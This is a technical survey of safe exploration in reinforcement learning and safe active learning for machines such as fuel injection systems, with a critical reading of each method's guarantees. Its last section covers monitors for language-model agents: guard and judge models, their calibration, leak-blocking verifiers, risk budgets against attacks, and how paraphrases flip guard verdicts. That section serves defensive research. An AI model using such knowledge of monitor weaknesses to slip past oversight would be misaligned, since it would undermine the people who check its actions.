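The robot can move up, down, left or right. It can drop any distance without damage but can climb only one level at a time. The unknown height is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. If the robot moves right from the start, it drops two levels and can't climb straight back. The only way home is clockwise through the other squares, and the last climb is possible only if the unknown height is at least 2. A test that looks at one action at a time would approve the move because the landing square is certain to be safe, even though that square is recoverable only with probability 0.8.

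### A return path with a set probability

The example is a small version of the grids in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012). The paper points out that most exploration methods assume *ergodicity*, which means the explorer can eventually get from any state to any other. Few physical systems have this property. A crashed helicopter, for example, can't fly back to where it started.

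They instead imagine that an operator recalls the explorer at a random time. An exploration policy is acceptable if some return policy would then bring the explorer home with at least a set probability. (They call this probability δ, but this report uses δ for the probability of failure.) If the operator is sure to recall the robot after the drop, a requirement of 0.8 allows the move and a requirement of 0.9 forbids it.

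The requirement applies to whole policies because a list of safe states can't account for how often the robot visits each one. It might be acceptable to cross a patch of sharp rock once but not a hundred times. The robot must also be able to follow the return policy given what it knows. Suppose a pit has two exits, one leading home and the other to a deeper pit, and the robot doesn't know which is which. A way home exists, but the robot has only a 50% chance of choosing it.

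Replacing unknown facts with their averages can also make a policy look safer than it is. In a model of the grid that uses averages, each attempt at the last climb succeeds with probability 0.8, so a robot that kept trying would be certain to get home. In reality the height is fixed, so the climb either always succeeds or always fails.

Deciding whether any policy meets the requirement is *NP-hard*, so no known method solves every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this with a standard logic puzzle called 3SAT. The puzzle lists conditions, each made of three statements, and asks whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every condition has at least one true statement. We can picture each condition as a wall across the way home, with three doors that open only if their statements are true. Setting one variable can open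 doors in some walls and close doors in others. The explorer has a chance of getting home only if some choice of settings opens a door in every wall, so a quick way to tell whether that chance exists would also solve the puzzle quickly.

Their tractable substitute uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for every uncertain move. If a move works always (with probability p) or never, the penalty is 2p(1 − p), which is 0.32 for the last climb in the example. Let v be the probability of getting home that the method credits to the robot when it reaches the unknown square. Then

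v = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × v − 0.32

and v is 0.6. The true probability is 0.8, so the method has doubled the chance of failure from 0.2 to 0.4. Moldovan and Abbeel report the same factor of two in their grids.

The method first finds the return policy with the highest credited probability from each state. It then finds the best exploration policy whose credited probability, averaged over possible recall times, meets the requirement. Both steps are standard problems with efficient solutions. Since the credited probability is never higher than the true one, every policy the method accepts meets the original requirement, but the method also rejects some policies that meet it.

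This guarantee is only as reliable as the explorer's initial beliefs about the terrain. It also doesn't cover the whole run. The algorithm replans after every step and treats its current position as the new home, so the risks accepted in successive plans can add up.

### Plans that end in a safe set

For machines that move continuously, Koller and colleagues use *model predictive control*, in which a controller plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The engineer supplies a set of safe states and a backup policy that will keep the system within its limits forever from any state in that set. For a car, this could be a small region around the centre of the lane and a simple steering controller. (The safe set here contains states, whereas SafeOpt's contains actions.) At each step, the controller does the following:

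1. It chooses a sequence of actions and computes a region that should contain the next state, then a region that should contain the state after that, and so on to the end of the plan.
2. It accepts the plan only if every region lies within the limits and the last region lies entirely inside the safe set.
3. It carries out the first action, records the result and looks for a new plan.
4. If it can't find one, it continues with the old plan, which ends in the safe set, and then switches to the backup policy.

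The regions grow because each prediction starts from an uncertain one. Suppose a learned model predicts a cart's next position to within 0.1 metres, and the effect it is learning can change by 0.5 metres for every metre the cart moves. If the controller knows the current position to within r metres, it knows the next position to within r + 0.5r + 0.1 metres. Starting from an exact position, the region extends 0.10, 0.25, 0.48, 0.81 and then 1.32 metres to either side of its centre over five steps. If the planned actions also correct half of any deviation, each step adds only 0.1 metres, and the region extends 0.5 metres after five steps. If the safe set extends 0.6 metres to either side, the controller could accept only the plan with corrections.

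The confidence bounds on the learned model are the only probabilistic part of this method. As in SafeOpt, they must hold for the whole run with probability at least 1 − δ. As long as they do, every accepted plan ends in the safe set, and the controller always has either a new plan or the rest of an old one to follow. The guarantee also requires a limit on the unknown function's norm and a working backup policy.

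In a simulated test of the method, a cart had to balance a pole while driving to a target near the end of a rail. A comparison controller that applied a chance constraint to each predicted step, but had no plan for returning to safety, crashed in 87.5% of runs when it planned 5 steps ahead, 10.4% with 10 steps and 18.7% with 15. The short plans missed later consequences. When planning further ahead, the controller often found no acceptable plan and had no fallback. With a two-step return plan added, it didn't crash at any of the three lengths.

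These results are good evidence for keeping a return plan, but they don't test the theorem. There were 48 runs at each length, too few to rule out a crash rate of several per cent. The experiments also fixed β at 2 and used a backup policy designed from the true equations of the simulated cart. An engineer working with a real machine would not have its true equations.

### Switching to a backup policy before the budget runs out

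Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, also rely on a backup policy but don't require the explorer to compute regions or return to a particular set. Their algorithm, SOOPER, gives each episode a budget for total cost, where costs might come from hitting obstacles and later costs count for less. Before each action, it checks whether

cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < budget

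The estimate assumes that the explorer takes the proposed action and then follows the backup policy for the rest of the episode. If the total is below the budget, the explorer takes the action. Otherwise, it uses the backup policy.

Suppose the budget is 10, the cost so far is 6 and the model predicts a future cost of 3. If the penalty for the model's uncertainty is 0.5, the total is 9.5, so the learned policy may act. In a less familiar state the penalty might be 2, and the total of 11 would trigger the backup.

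The explorer trains its policy in a learned simulation. A simulated episode ends whenever the explorer would have switched to its backup policy in the real environment, and the explorer then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the backup would have earned. Avoiding the switch therefore helps the explorer only when the route it takes instead earns more than the backup would.

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode. It assumes that:

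- the noise is Gaussian;
- the dynamics, rewards and costs have known Lipschitz constants;
- the dynamics have a known limit on their norm;
- the model's confidence bounds hold throughout;
- the backup policy meets the budget under every model that was plausible at the start.

This limits average harm, so a single episode can exceed the budget. Wendl and colleagues leave constraints on particular states for future work.

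This guarantee depends on learning only through the cost estimate, which the theorem requires to be very pessimistic. Its formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by 5,940 for a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, noise of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2, and costs and kernel values of at most 1. An uncertainty of 0.001 would then add about 6 to the estimated cost of a single step, although no step can cost more than 1. An explorer with these settings would hardly ever leave the backup policy.

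In the experiments, several neural networks predict the next state, and the algorithm measures uncertainty by how much their predictions differ. The predictions can be similar and still be wrong, so the evidence for safety in this version comes from the tests. SOOPER stayed within its budget in all five simulated tasks in which the backup policy came from a simulator with the wrong dynamics. It also did so in a task with camera images as input, and in one where the backup policy came from two million recorded steps.

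The most convincing test used a real remote-controlled race car, which had to reach a target behind three tyres. Wendl and colleagues repeated the training five times. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the reward of its backup policy, and the measured costs stayed within the budget throughout.

### Cheaper safe sets

Updating a Gaussian process takes time that grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so updating with ten times as much data takes about a thousand times as long. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) replace the Gaussian process with a local average in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*. Their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, keeps running totals for each square of a grid, and a new measurement changes only the totals of nearby squares. Each update therefore takes the same time however much data the explorer has.

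The explorer certifies new squares from the lower bounds and the Lipschitz constant L, as SafeOpt does. A square joins the safe set only if the explorer can also reach it from the existing set in one move and return through certified squares. The explorer knows the effect of every move in advance here, so only the safety of the squares is uncertain. If L and the limit on the noise are valid, the whole run has no violations with probability at least 1 − δ.

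The method learns the local average, and the limit on its error doesn't shrink to zero. With the settings used for a grid of 400 squares, the limit is about 0.33 after one nearby measurement and 0.12 after 25, and it never falls below 0.08. The limit includes L multiplied by the averaging distance because neighbouring squares can have different values.

Murali and colleagues also tested the method on a map of Martian terrain, where slopes above 29° counted as unsafe. Their method had no violations, and a Gaussian process method had one. However, they kept the value of L from their artificial grid. If distance is measured in squares, this value means a slope of 29° can rise to at most 32.4° in the next square, which seems doubtful near a crater.

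They also report certifying 1,979 safe states, nearly three times as many as the comparison method. The grid they describe has only 1,600 squares, a sixth of them unsafe, so this figure can't be right for that grid.

### Barrier functions

A *barrier function* B gives every state a number that is low at the start and high wherever the system is unsafe. Suppose B is at most η at the start and at least ν in every unsafe state, and rises by at most c per step on average. A theorem published by Kushner in 1967 then limits the probability of reaching an unsafe state within T steps to

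(η + cT) / ν

With η = 0.02, ν = 1 and c = 0.0001, the limit for 1,000 steps is 12%. The average value of B can't exceed 0.12 after that many steps, so B is unlikely to reach 1. Unlike Koller and colleagues' argument, this one allows for random movement at every step, but its limit rises with the length of the run.

In *Kernel-Based Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Majumdar, Singh and Soudjani (2026) learn B while they train a controller. They fit B to past states labelled safe or unsafe. To find c, they estimate the average next value of B from earlier transitions that resemble the current one, and add a margin for error. The certified probability therefore depends on two learned quantities, B and c.

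The certified probabilities of safety for seven simulated machines range from 57% to 97%, but two details of the calculation make these figures doubtful. The printed formula for c takes the lowest value over all states, which may be a misprint, since Kushner's theorem applies only if the value holds in every state. The error margin is meant to hold with 99.999% confidence, but the multiplier used in the calculation gives only 99.3% by the paper's own formula.

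The certificate also doesn't cover training. The algorithm corrects an action only when the system is already in an unsafe state, so it can shorten a violation but can't prevent the first one. Violations during training ranged from 24 in 200,000 steps for an inverted pendulum to 105,113 in 600,000 for a four-legged robot. The robot's rate, more than a sixth of its training steps, would be acceptable only in a simulator.

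### Shields and safety critics

A *shield* checks the actions a learned policy proposes and blocks the unsafe ones or makes them less likely. A shield that checks only one step ahead can miss a trap like the drop in the grid. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) applies the shield to *options*, which are behaviours that last several steps, such as driving to the next intersection.

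The designer writes logical rules that give the probability that a single step is safe. A *safety critic*, a learned function, estimates the probability that the whole option will be safe. If an option always takes three steps, with safety probabilities of 0.99, 0.95 and 0.90, the option's probability of being safe is their product, about 0.85. When the steps can vary, the critic learns the average product. After each step, it multiplies that step's probability by its current estimate for the rest of the option, and moves the estimate it made before the step towards the result.

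The shield multiplies the policy's probability for each option by the critic's estimate of the probability that the option is safe, then rescales the results. Suppose the policy chooses option A with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4, and the critic estimates that A has a 10% chance of being safe and B has a 90% chance. The products are 0.06 and 0.36, so the new probabilities are 0.14 and 0.86. The chance of an unsafe choice falls from 58% to 21%.

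This is a large improvement but not a chance constraint, because nothing keeps the remaining risk below a chosen α. For example, if every available option is 10% safe, the shield changes nothing. Ascari and colleagues prove that repeated updates would reach the correct values if the critic could average exactly over what might happen next. They do not bound the error of a critic trained on a finite number of steps.

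The tests used two simulated city maps, with 500,000 steps and ten repetitions on each. On one map, the car had a 30% chance at every step of repeating its previous action, so braking late could fail. The option shield had 75% fewer violations on this map than a one-step lookahead shield when the critic learned during training, and 98% fewer when the critic had been trained beforehand. The 98% figure excludes any violations that occurred while collecting data for the critic.

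On the larger map, the critic that learned during training reduced violations by 83% compared with a method that adjusts a penalty for unsafe behaviour. That method had about 770 violations per run when Ascari and colleagues tuned it, so roughly 130 would remain with the critic. The reduction is useful in a simulator, but 130 violations per run would be too many on a street with pedestrians.

### Do safer methods explore too little or scale poorly?

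A common objection to certified methods is that they are too cautious to learn much and their calculations are too slow for large systems. The results on this are mixed.

| Test | With the safety method | Comparison | Computing time (safety method; comparison) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars map, return probability 0.98 (Moldovan and Abbeel) | Information gained: 7,680 | 3,214 with no safety rule | 5.9; 1.6 seconds per step |
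| Cart and pole, planning 15 steps ahead (Koller and colleagues) | Final cost: 163 | 153 in runs that didn't crash | Not reported |
| Mars map with slope limit (Murali and colleagues) | Mean reward: 0.98 | 0.57 with a Gaussian process | 0.8; 10.7 seconds for exploration |
| Four-legged robot (Majumdar and colleagues) | Reward: 5,820 | 1,404 for the best of four other methods | 24,208; at most 10,608 seconds of training |
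| Larger city map, critic learning during training (Ascari and colleagues) | Solves the task | Also solves it with options and no shield | 156; 115 seconds per 100,000 steps |

Caution can increase exploration when mistakes are permanent. On the first Mars map, the explorer with no safety rule soon got stuck in a crater and learned less than any of the cautious ones. But among the cautious explorers, a stricter requirement reduced learning. Lowering the required return probability from 0.98 to 0.70 raised the information gained from 7,680 to 35,975. The simpler method that used average terrain did as badly as no safety rule, even when it required a return probability of 0.98.

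In the cart-and-pole test, safety added only about 7% to the cost when the controller planned 15 steps ahead for performance. With 10 steps, the cost was four times that of the comparison controller, and with 5, the cart never crashed but failed to do its task. A low violation count can therefore mean that the explorer achieved very little. On the larger city map, the one-step shield likewise had few violations but never learned to reach the goal.

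The complaint about scale is stronger. Moldovan and Abbeel's method takes 5.9 seconds to plan each step, so planning the 15,000 steps of the Mars test would take about a day, on a map of only 5,000 squares. They used 2012 software, so it would be faster today. Murali and colleagues avoid most of the computation by using local averages, but the explorer then needs more measurements, and the method still requires a finite list of states and known moves.

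Larger systems have so far required weaker guarantees. Majumdar and colleagues recorded 923 violations while training a simulated humanoid with 376 state variables, though the final policy had none in testing. SOOPER can learn from camera images and control a real car, but it limits only the average cost and relies on neural networks' estimates of their own uncertainty.

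## How are engines and other machines tested without damaging them?

Engineers who calibrate an engine usually want a model of its whole operating range, so they can later try settings on a computer instead of a test bench. SafeOpt doesn't suit this purpose because it skips settings that can't be the best and don't help enlarge the safe set. *Active learning* instead picks each measurement for how much it will improve the model, and safe active learning adds a limit on the predicted probability of damage.

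### The most informative measurement that is safe enough

The method uses two models. One predicts whatever the engineer wants to learn about, such as emissions, and the other predicts the safety value q. At each step the explorer solves

maximise I(x) subject to P(q(x) ≥ h) ≥ 1 − α

where I(x) is the information that a trial at x would add to the first model. The second model supplies the probability. If both are Gaussian processes, the usual measure of information is entropy, which ranks actions in the same order as the first model's standard deviation. The explorer therefore takes the action whose emissions are most uncertain, among those whose temperature, say, is very likely to stay within its limit.

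Schreiter, Nguyen-Tuong and colleagues described an early version in *Safe Exploration for Active Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2015). Their safety model was a classifier, which learns the boundary between safe and unsafe inputs from labelled examples. A label of "safe" doesn't show how close a trial came to the limit, so most later methods predict a continuous safety value. The 2015 method also treated each measurement as a single point, taken with the machine in a steady state.

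### Ramps in a fuel injection system

An engine that is speeding up behaves differently from one running at constant speed, so a model of its dynamics needs data from changing inputs. Zimmer, Meister and Nguyen-Tuong (2024), in *Safe Active Learning for Time-Series Modeling with Gaussian Processes*, therefore choose a whole stretch of inputs at a time. (This is a corrected version of a 2018 conference paper.)

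The main test case is a system that injects fuel into an engine at high pressure. The explorer controls the engine speed and an actuation signal, and a bad combination of the two can raise the fuel pressure enough to damage the system. The pressure must stay below 18 megapascals, about 180 times atmospheric pressure. The pressure depends on recent inputs as well as current ones, so the model takes seven numbers: four successive engine speeds and three values of the signal. For each action, the explorer chooses new inputs, and the system moves to them from the current ones along a straight line, called a ramp, with measurements at five points.

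The safety value is 1 − exp((p − 18)/λ), where p is the pressure and λ sets how quickly the value falls near the limit. If λ is 2, a pressure of 16 gives a value of 0.63, 18 gives zero and 20 gives −1.72. Before any data is collected, the safety model has a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1 everywhere, so it gives an untested region a 2% chance of being safe.

Zimmer and colleagues measure the information in a ramp using the determinant of the covariance matrix of its five predicted outcomes, which accounts for overlap between the measurements. For two outcomes with variance 1, the determinant is 1 if they are uncorrelated but 0.19 if their correlation is 0.9, because the second measurement mostly repeats the first.

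The safety theorem splits δ equally among the ramps, so for 250 ramps and δ = 0.05, α would be 0.0002. It assumes that the starting data are good enough for the safety model's uncertainty to be correct.

The fuel experiment was far less strict. It began with 25 trajectories around a safe point that an expert had chosen, and the explorer then planned 250 more. In the main comparison, the tolerated probability α was 0.5 in one version of the paper and 0.8 in the other. Even at 0.5, the explorer can run a ramp that has an even chance of exceeding the pressure limit, and α is 2,500 times the value the theorem would require for δ = 0.05.

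The model improved faster than one trained on random ramps that had passed the same safety test, and it learned the extent of the safe region sooner. Zimmer and colleagues plot the model errors and violations over five repetitions but give no exact figures. In a simulated test with no safety constraint, more than 40% of the ramps were unsafe.

The erratum replaces the plots for the simulated and fuel experiments because the originals contained inconsistencies. It also narrows a theorem about how quickly the model's uncertainty shrinks. The original theorem compared the explorer's ramps with any others, but the proof works only for ramps that start at the same point. The safety theorem is unchanged.

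### Keeping the highest point under the limit

A ramp is safe only if its highest pressure stays under the limit, which is harder to check than a single point. Suppose each of five points is safe with probability 0.99. The whole ramp is then safe with probability 0.99 if the pressures at those points always rise and fall together, and 0.95 if they are independent. Real ramps fall between these two cases, and no simple formula gives that probability.

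The standard approach is to draw many possible pressure curves from the safety model and count how many cross the limit. This is slow when α is small, because crossings are rare. If the true probability of crossing is 0.001, estimating it with a typical error of 10% takes about 100,000 simulated curves.

Tebbe, Zimmer and colleagues (2024), in *Efficiently Computable Safety Bounds for Gaussian Processes in Active Learning*, avoid counting rare events. Let μ be the predicted safety value at a point on the ramp, which must be positive, and let Z be the value on one simulated curve. They compute the relative shortfall (μ − Z)/μ at every point. The shortfall is zero on average and reaches 1 when the curve touches the limit, so a ramp is unsafe exactly when its largest shortfall is at least 1. A known result about Gaussian processes, the Borell-TIS inequality, then gives

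P(unsafe) ≤ 1 − Φ((1 − m)/s)

Here m is the median of the largest shortfall, and s is the largest standard deviation of the shortfall at any single point. The model gives s directly, so only m needs simulation. A median is easy to estimate because half of the curves fall on each side of it.

Suppose the predicted safety value at each of five points is four standard deviations above the limit, so s is 0.25. If a simulation gives m = 0.2, the bound is 1 − Φ(3.2), or 0.0007, and the ramp passes at α = 0.001. If the five points were perfectly correlated, m would be zero and the bound would equal the true probability, 0.00003. If they were independent, m would be 0.28 and the bound would be 0.002, about 13 times the true probability in that case, so the explorer would reject a ramp that meets the requirement.

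Tebbe and colleagues reduce this problem by combining the bound with ordinary counting. They simulate 100 curves, then keep doubling the number until one of the two methods shows that the ramp is safe or the counting shows that it isn't. If neither happens within a set number of curves, they reject the ramp. They compared four methods on the fuel system, giving each the same computing time and averaging the results over ten runs.

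| Method | α per ramp | Ramps completed | Unsafe points | Model error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting, fixed number of curves | 0.1 | 12.7 | 1.5 | 11.63 |
| Counting, fixed number of curves | 0.001 | 12.5 | 1.2 | 11.72 |
| Counting, stopping early | 0.1 | 74.8 | 10.1 | 10.89 |
| Counting, stopping early | 0.001 | 94.9 | 6.1 | 11.54 |
| Bound alone, stopping early | 0.1 | 111.0 | 16.7 | 10.51 |
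| Bound alone, stopping early | 0.001 | 131.1 | 7.8 | 11.07 |
| Counting and bound, stopping early | 0.1 | 72.7 | 9.1 | 10.83 |
| Counting and bound, stopping early | 0.001 | 134.3 | 10.8 | 10.92 |

At α = 0.001, the combined method completed almost 11 times as many ramps as the fixed method. Most of the gain came from stopping early, since the fixed method simulated about 3.3 million curves for every check. The bound added roughly another 40%. The extra ramps lowered the model's error by only 7%. On a simpler test function with two inputs, the new methods completed up to about 6.5 times as many ramps as the fixed method.

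The violations are more worrying. With α = 0.001 and 134 ramps, a correct safety model would give about 0.13 unsafe ramps per run. The runs contained 10.8 unsafe points on average. If each ramp contributed five points, as in the original experiment, at least two ramps per run were unsafe, or 16 times the expected number. Making α a hundred times smaller reduced the unsafe points per ramp only from 0.13 to 0.08. The theorem of Tebbe and colleagues guarantees that the explorer rarely misjudges the probability under the model, but it doesn't help if the model is wrong about the pressure.

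### Machines that change during the test

Sensors get dirty and the surroundings warm up or cool down, so a measurement from this morning may be of little use this afternoon. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer (2024), in *Future-aware Safe Active Learning of Time Varying Systems using Gaussian Processes*, treat time as an extra input to the model. The explorer can't choose the time, but it can choose measurements that will still be useful later. Their method picks the measurement that would leave the lowest average uncertainty over the whole operating range, now and over a future period. The entropy rule instead picks the point where the model is most uncertain now, which is often at the edge of the range, where a measurement gives little information about the rest.

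Their safety rule requires the predicted mean plus two standard deviations to stay below the limit. Under the model, a point that only just passes is safe with probability Φ(2), or about 97.7%. Lange-Hegermann and Zimmer warn that this figure applies to a point picked at random, and that the points an explorer picks may be less safe.

In a simulated system with seasonal changes, more than 99.5% of measurements were safe. The new method needed 30% of the test period to reach the accuracy that the entropy rule reached after 50%. The second system drifted so strongly that its safe area shrank by half. The new method again had a lower model error, but only 96.2% to 96.5% of measurements were safe, whichever rule picked them. Every approved point was supposed to have at least a 97.7% chance of being safe, so with a correct model, at least 97.7% of measurements should have been safe on average.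 The test covered 500 runs of 100 measurements, so the shortfall is unlikely to be bad luck.

They also tested the method on the fuel system, represented by a formula in their code. After 250 steps it was as accurate as the entropy rule after 1,000, which would save three quarters of the measuring time. It was also safer, with 99.2% of points under the pressure limit compared with 97.5%, or 8 violations instead of 25 in a run of 1,000 steps.

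### Borrowing data from a similar machine

Safe active learning usually lacks the Lipschitz condition that stops SafeOpt from crossing an unsafe gap, but it still tends to stay near its starting data. Li, Duennbier and colleagues (2024) prove why in *Global Safe Sequential Learning via Efficient Knowledge Transfer*. With most kernels, the correlation between two points fades with distance, so the model's predictions return to its prior at points far from the data. If that prior is centred on the safety threshold, the predicted probability of safety at those points is close to 50%, and no reasonable α would allow a trial.

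They calculate that, in an example with ten measurements and a length scale of about 0.13, no point more than 0.56 from the data can pass the two-standard-deviation test, as long as the measurements are of normal size overall. The second safe region in the example is more than 0.7 away, so the explorer will never reach it from the first.

Manufacturers often have plenty of data from an earlier machine of the same kind. Li, Duennbier and colleagues model the new machine's safety function as the old one's plus a difference, and learn both parts. Suppose the old data show that a distant setting had a safety value of 1.5, with almost no uncertainty, and the model expects the new machine's value to be within about 0.5 of that (one standard deviation). The setting is three standard deviations above a threshold of zero, so the explorer may try it even though nobody has tested the new machine nearby.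 If the standard deviation were 1 instead, the margin would be only 1.5 standard deviations and the explorer would rule the setting out. The safety of such a jump depends on how accurately the model estimates the similarity between the two machines.

On three sets of artificial functions, the method explored an average of 1.8, 2.8 and 2.0 separate safe regions, compared with 1.0, 1.3 and 1.0 for the same explorer without the old data. These tests were favourable to the method because the researchers kept only functions with at least two safe regions that were also partly safe in the old data.

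Another test used recorded data from two related engines, with a limit on temperature. With transfer between the engines, the explorer mapped the safe region using far fewer measurements than without it, but its model of emissions was no more accurate. Only 93.6% of its 200 choices were safe, below the intended 97.7%. That is about 13 violations, when fewer than five would be expected. Without transfer, 95.4% were safe. Some of the violations may have been harmless, because the test also counted unusually low temperatures as unsafe, mainly to remove outliers.

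More data also makes a Gaussian process slower. Li, Duennbier and colleagues fit the old machine's part of the model once and then leave it fixed, which cut the last model update on the engine data from 503 seconds to 18.5. An explorer with no data from the old machine took 10.5 seconds.

### A selector trained in advance

Even ten seconds between measurements is too long for some machines. In *Amortized Safe Active Learning for Real-Time Data Acquisition*, Li, Toussaint and colleagues (2025) do the slow computation before the test begins. They generate large numbers of artificial machines, each with one random function to learn and another for safety, and train a neural network to choose measurements on them. During the real test, the network takes the measurements so far as input and outputs the next one to make, without fitting a model or solving an optimisation problem.

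During training, the network's score is the sum of an information score and a safety score, −ln max(γ, p), where p is the probability that the proposed measurement is unsafe. With γ = 0.05, a proposal with a 50% risk gets a safety score of 0.7, while proposals with 5% and 1% risks both get 3.0, because reducing the risk below γ does not raise the safety score. Without this cap, the safety score could grow indefinitely and discourage exploration.

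The method trades the safety score off against information instead of enforcing it as a constraint, so enough information can make up for a higher risk. Nothing checks the network's proposal against α before the machine carries it out. Li, Toussaint and colleagues acknowledge that their method has no theoretical safety guarantee, but argue that the usual guarantees rely on well-chosen model settings, which engineers rarely have.

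They tested the network five times on each of two artificial functions and two real data sets, one of them from an engine. More than 95% of its choices were safe on all four, as intended. It was at least ten times faster than the methods that use Gaussian processes and about as accurate, except on one artificial function, where it was slightly less accurate. However, the problems had only two or three inputs, and a separate network is needed for each number of inputs. The training also assumes that the safe region lies around the middle of the range, so a machine that is safe only near one edge would be unlike any of the training examples.

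### Automatic stops

Zimmer and colleagues note that, in practice, the fuel system interrupts a ramp when it detects a pressure above the limit, and the explorer then records the ramp as unsafe. This record helps locate the boundary. α therefore mainly controls how often the test is interrupted, and an engineer may reasonably accept many interruptions to learn faster. An α of 0.5 would be reckless, however, if the safety estimate were the machine's only protection.

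A stop also affects what the safety model should predict, because the sensor reading that triggers it can exceed the limit by chance when the true value is safe. Li, Duennbier and colleagues therefore apply their test to the next noisy reading instead of the true value, which requires a larger margin.

The violation rates in this section are therefore a poor guide to how often a machine would be damaged. Suppose 6.4% of trials exceed the limit, as with the recorded engine data, and the stop fails to act in time once in 1,000 cases. If the two failures are independent, the chance of damage in 200 trials is about 1.3%. Without the stop, about 13 trials would exceed the limit, and damage would depend on how much margin the designers had built in. A machine that finishes a test undamaged is thus weak evidence that the safety estimate was accurate.

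The stop and the safety model are unlikely to be independent if they use the same sensor. A pressure gauge that reads too low would lead the model to approve dangerous ramps and would also delay the stop. Giving the stop its own sensor removes this shared weakness. The stop must also act faster than the pressure can rise, and its limit must be far enough below the point of damage to allow for some overshoot.

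Tests on recorded data put no machine at risk, but the explorer can choose only from settings that someone has already run. If the operators avoided the most dangerous settings, the explorer can't make the mistakes that would matter most on a real test bench.

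## Can learned predictors keep language models and agents within a risk limit?

A pressure gauge soon shows an engineer how close each engine test came to the limit, but no instrument measures the harm in a chatbot's reply. Software *agents*, language models that carry out tasks by calling tools such as email or a database, can also do damage that appears only several steps later. Developers therefore need a substitute for direct measurement before they can limit the risk.

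### What takes the place of the safety function

For a reply, the usual substitute is the score of a *guard model*, a second language model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. For a tool call, it can be the verdict of a judge model that checks the call before it runs. In *ToolSafe* (2026), this verdict depends on the proposed call, the history so far, the user's request and, if available, the tool's description. A third option is a model's forecast of what the call will lead to.

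All three are safety estimates. The true value q of a reply is what a careful reviewer would decide about it, and reviewers can disagree. The outcome of a tool call is often easier to check, for example by seeing whether a confidential file left the company.

A chance constraint requires a probability, and a guard model's score may not be a reliable one. A guard is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are correct. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports an average gap between confidence and accuracy of 13.8 percentage points for Qwen3Guard and 8.8 points for the paper's own guard, LLaDA-Guard. With gaps that large, a guard's 99% confidence that a text is safe does not establish that the risk is 1%.

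LLaDA-Guard estimates the probability of the text if it were unsafe and if it were safe, then takes the logarithm of the ratio. A result of 3 means a 95% chance that the text is unsafe if safe and unsafe texts are equally common, but only about a 17% chance if 1% of texts are unsafe. A developer therefore has to adjust the score for how common unsafe texts are in the traffic the guard will see.

One tool call can also depend on several uncertain judgements. Suppose an agent removes sensitive data from file A, merges the result with file B and sends it to another company. A classifier gives file A a 0.9 chance of being sensitive and file B a 0.2 chance, and the redaction tool fails 10% of the time. If these three events are independent, the chance of a leak is 0.272. But the tool might fail on the kind of data that A contains. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*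 (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) therefore computes the highest probability of a leak consistent with the three probabilities, which is 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3. A monitor that blocks transfers with a risk of 30% or more would stop this one, but would allow it if it assumed independence.

The exact calculation grows exponentially with the number of facts, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues use a faster one that never underestimates the worst-case risk. In tests on recorded shell commands with a limit of 20%, it caught every transfer whose worst-case risk was over the limit, while a simulation that assumed independence caught 60% of them. However, they generated the classifier probabilities at random and compared each method with the exact worst case, so the tests check the arithmetic but provide little evidence about how often real agents leak data. The method also assumes that an attacker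 can't make the classifier or the redaction tool fail more often. On long runs the worst-case bound can rise to 1, and the monitor would then block every transfer.

*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the whole task a single risk budget. Before each step, the system samples possible outcomes, takes a weighted average of the highest risk scores among them and checks that it fits within the remaining budget. For example, if nine of ten sampled outcomes score 1 and the tenth scores 8, the plain average of 1.7 would fit within a remaining budget of 4, but the worst tenth, at 8, would not. With the model Llama3-70B, this reduced the success rate of one type of attack from 45.5% to 14.0%, and of another from 87.8% to 43.5%. The risk scores come from fixed rules and a language model's ratings, so the budget limits a score, not the probability of harm.

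### Why text has no obvious distance

SafeOpt's expansion rule needs a distance between actions and a Lipschitz constant L. The distance between two engine settings is obvious, but counting changed characters works badly for text, because adding "not" can reverse an instruction. A command that deletes the folder /data/old differs by only four characters from one that deletes everything in /data.

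Measuring distance by meaning has its own problem, because guard scores can change sharply between sentences that mean the same thing. *Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) describes a guard that gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. If the two refusals are equally safe, at least one score is wrong by 0.285 or more. LoSBO can allow for errors of this size by subtracting 0.285 from every score. With a threshold of 0.5, a reply would then need a score of at least 0.785 to be certified even from its own score, and errors on other sentences might be larger.

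Pinneri and Louizos tested six guard models on paraphrased replies. Of the replies that a guard confidently called unsafe, 36% to 75% had at least one paraphrase that the same guard called safe. Of those it confidently called safe, fewer than 1% flipped the other way. Some of the unsafe groups were probably small, since their rates are round figures such as 50%, 60% and 75%. A small language model wrote and checked the paraphrases, so a few may have changed the meaning. Training the guards to score paraphrases alike reduced but did not eliminate the flips. For the larger LLaMA Guard, the average flip rate fell from 45% to 25%.

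A guard model converts text into lists of numbers, and the distances between these can be measured. But *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proved that standard self-attention, the central operation in these models, has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. Real inputs are bounded, and *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) notes that a constant then exists. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026), the known upper bounds on this constant grow with the length of the text and the size of the inputs, so for long texts they may be too loose to certify anything. They also limit how fast the guard's score changes, whereas SafeOpt needs a limit on how fast the true safety changes.

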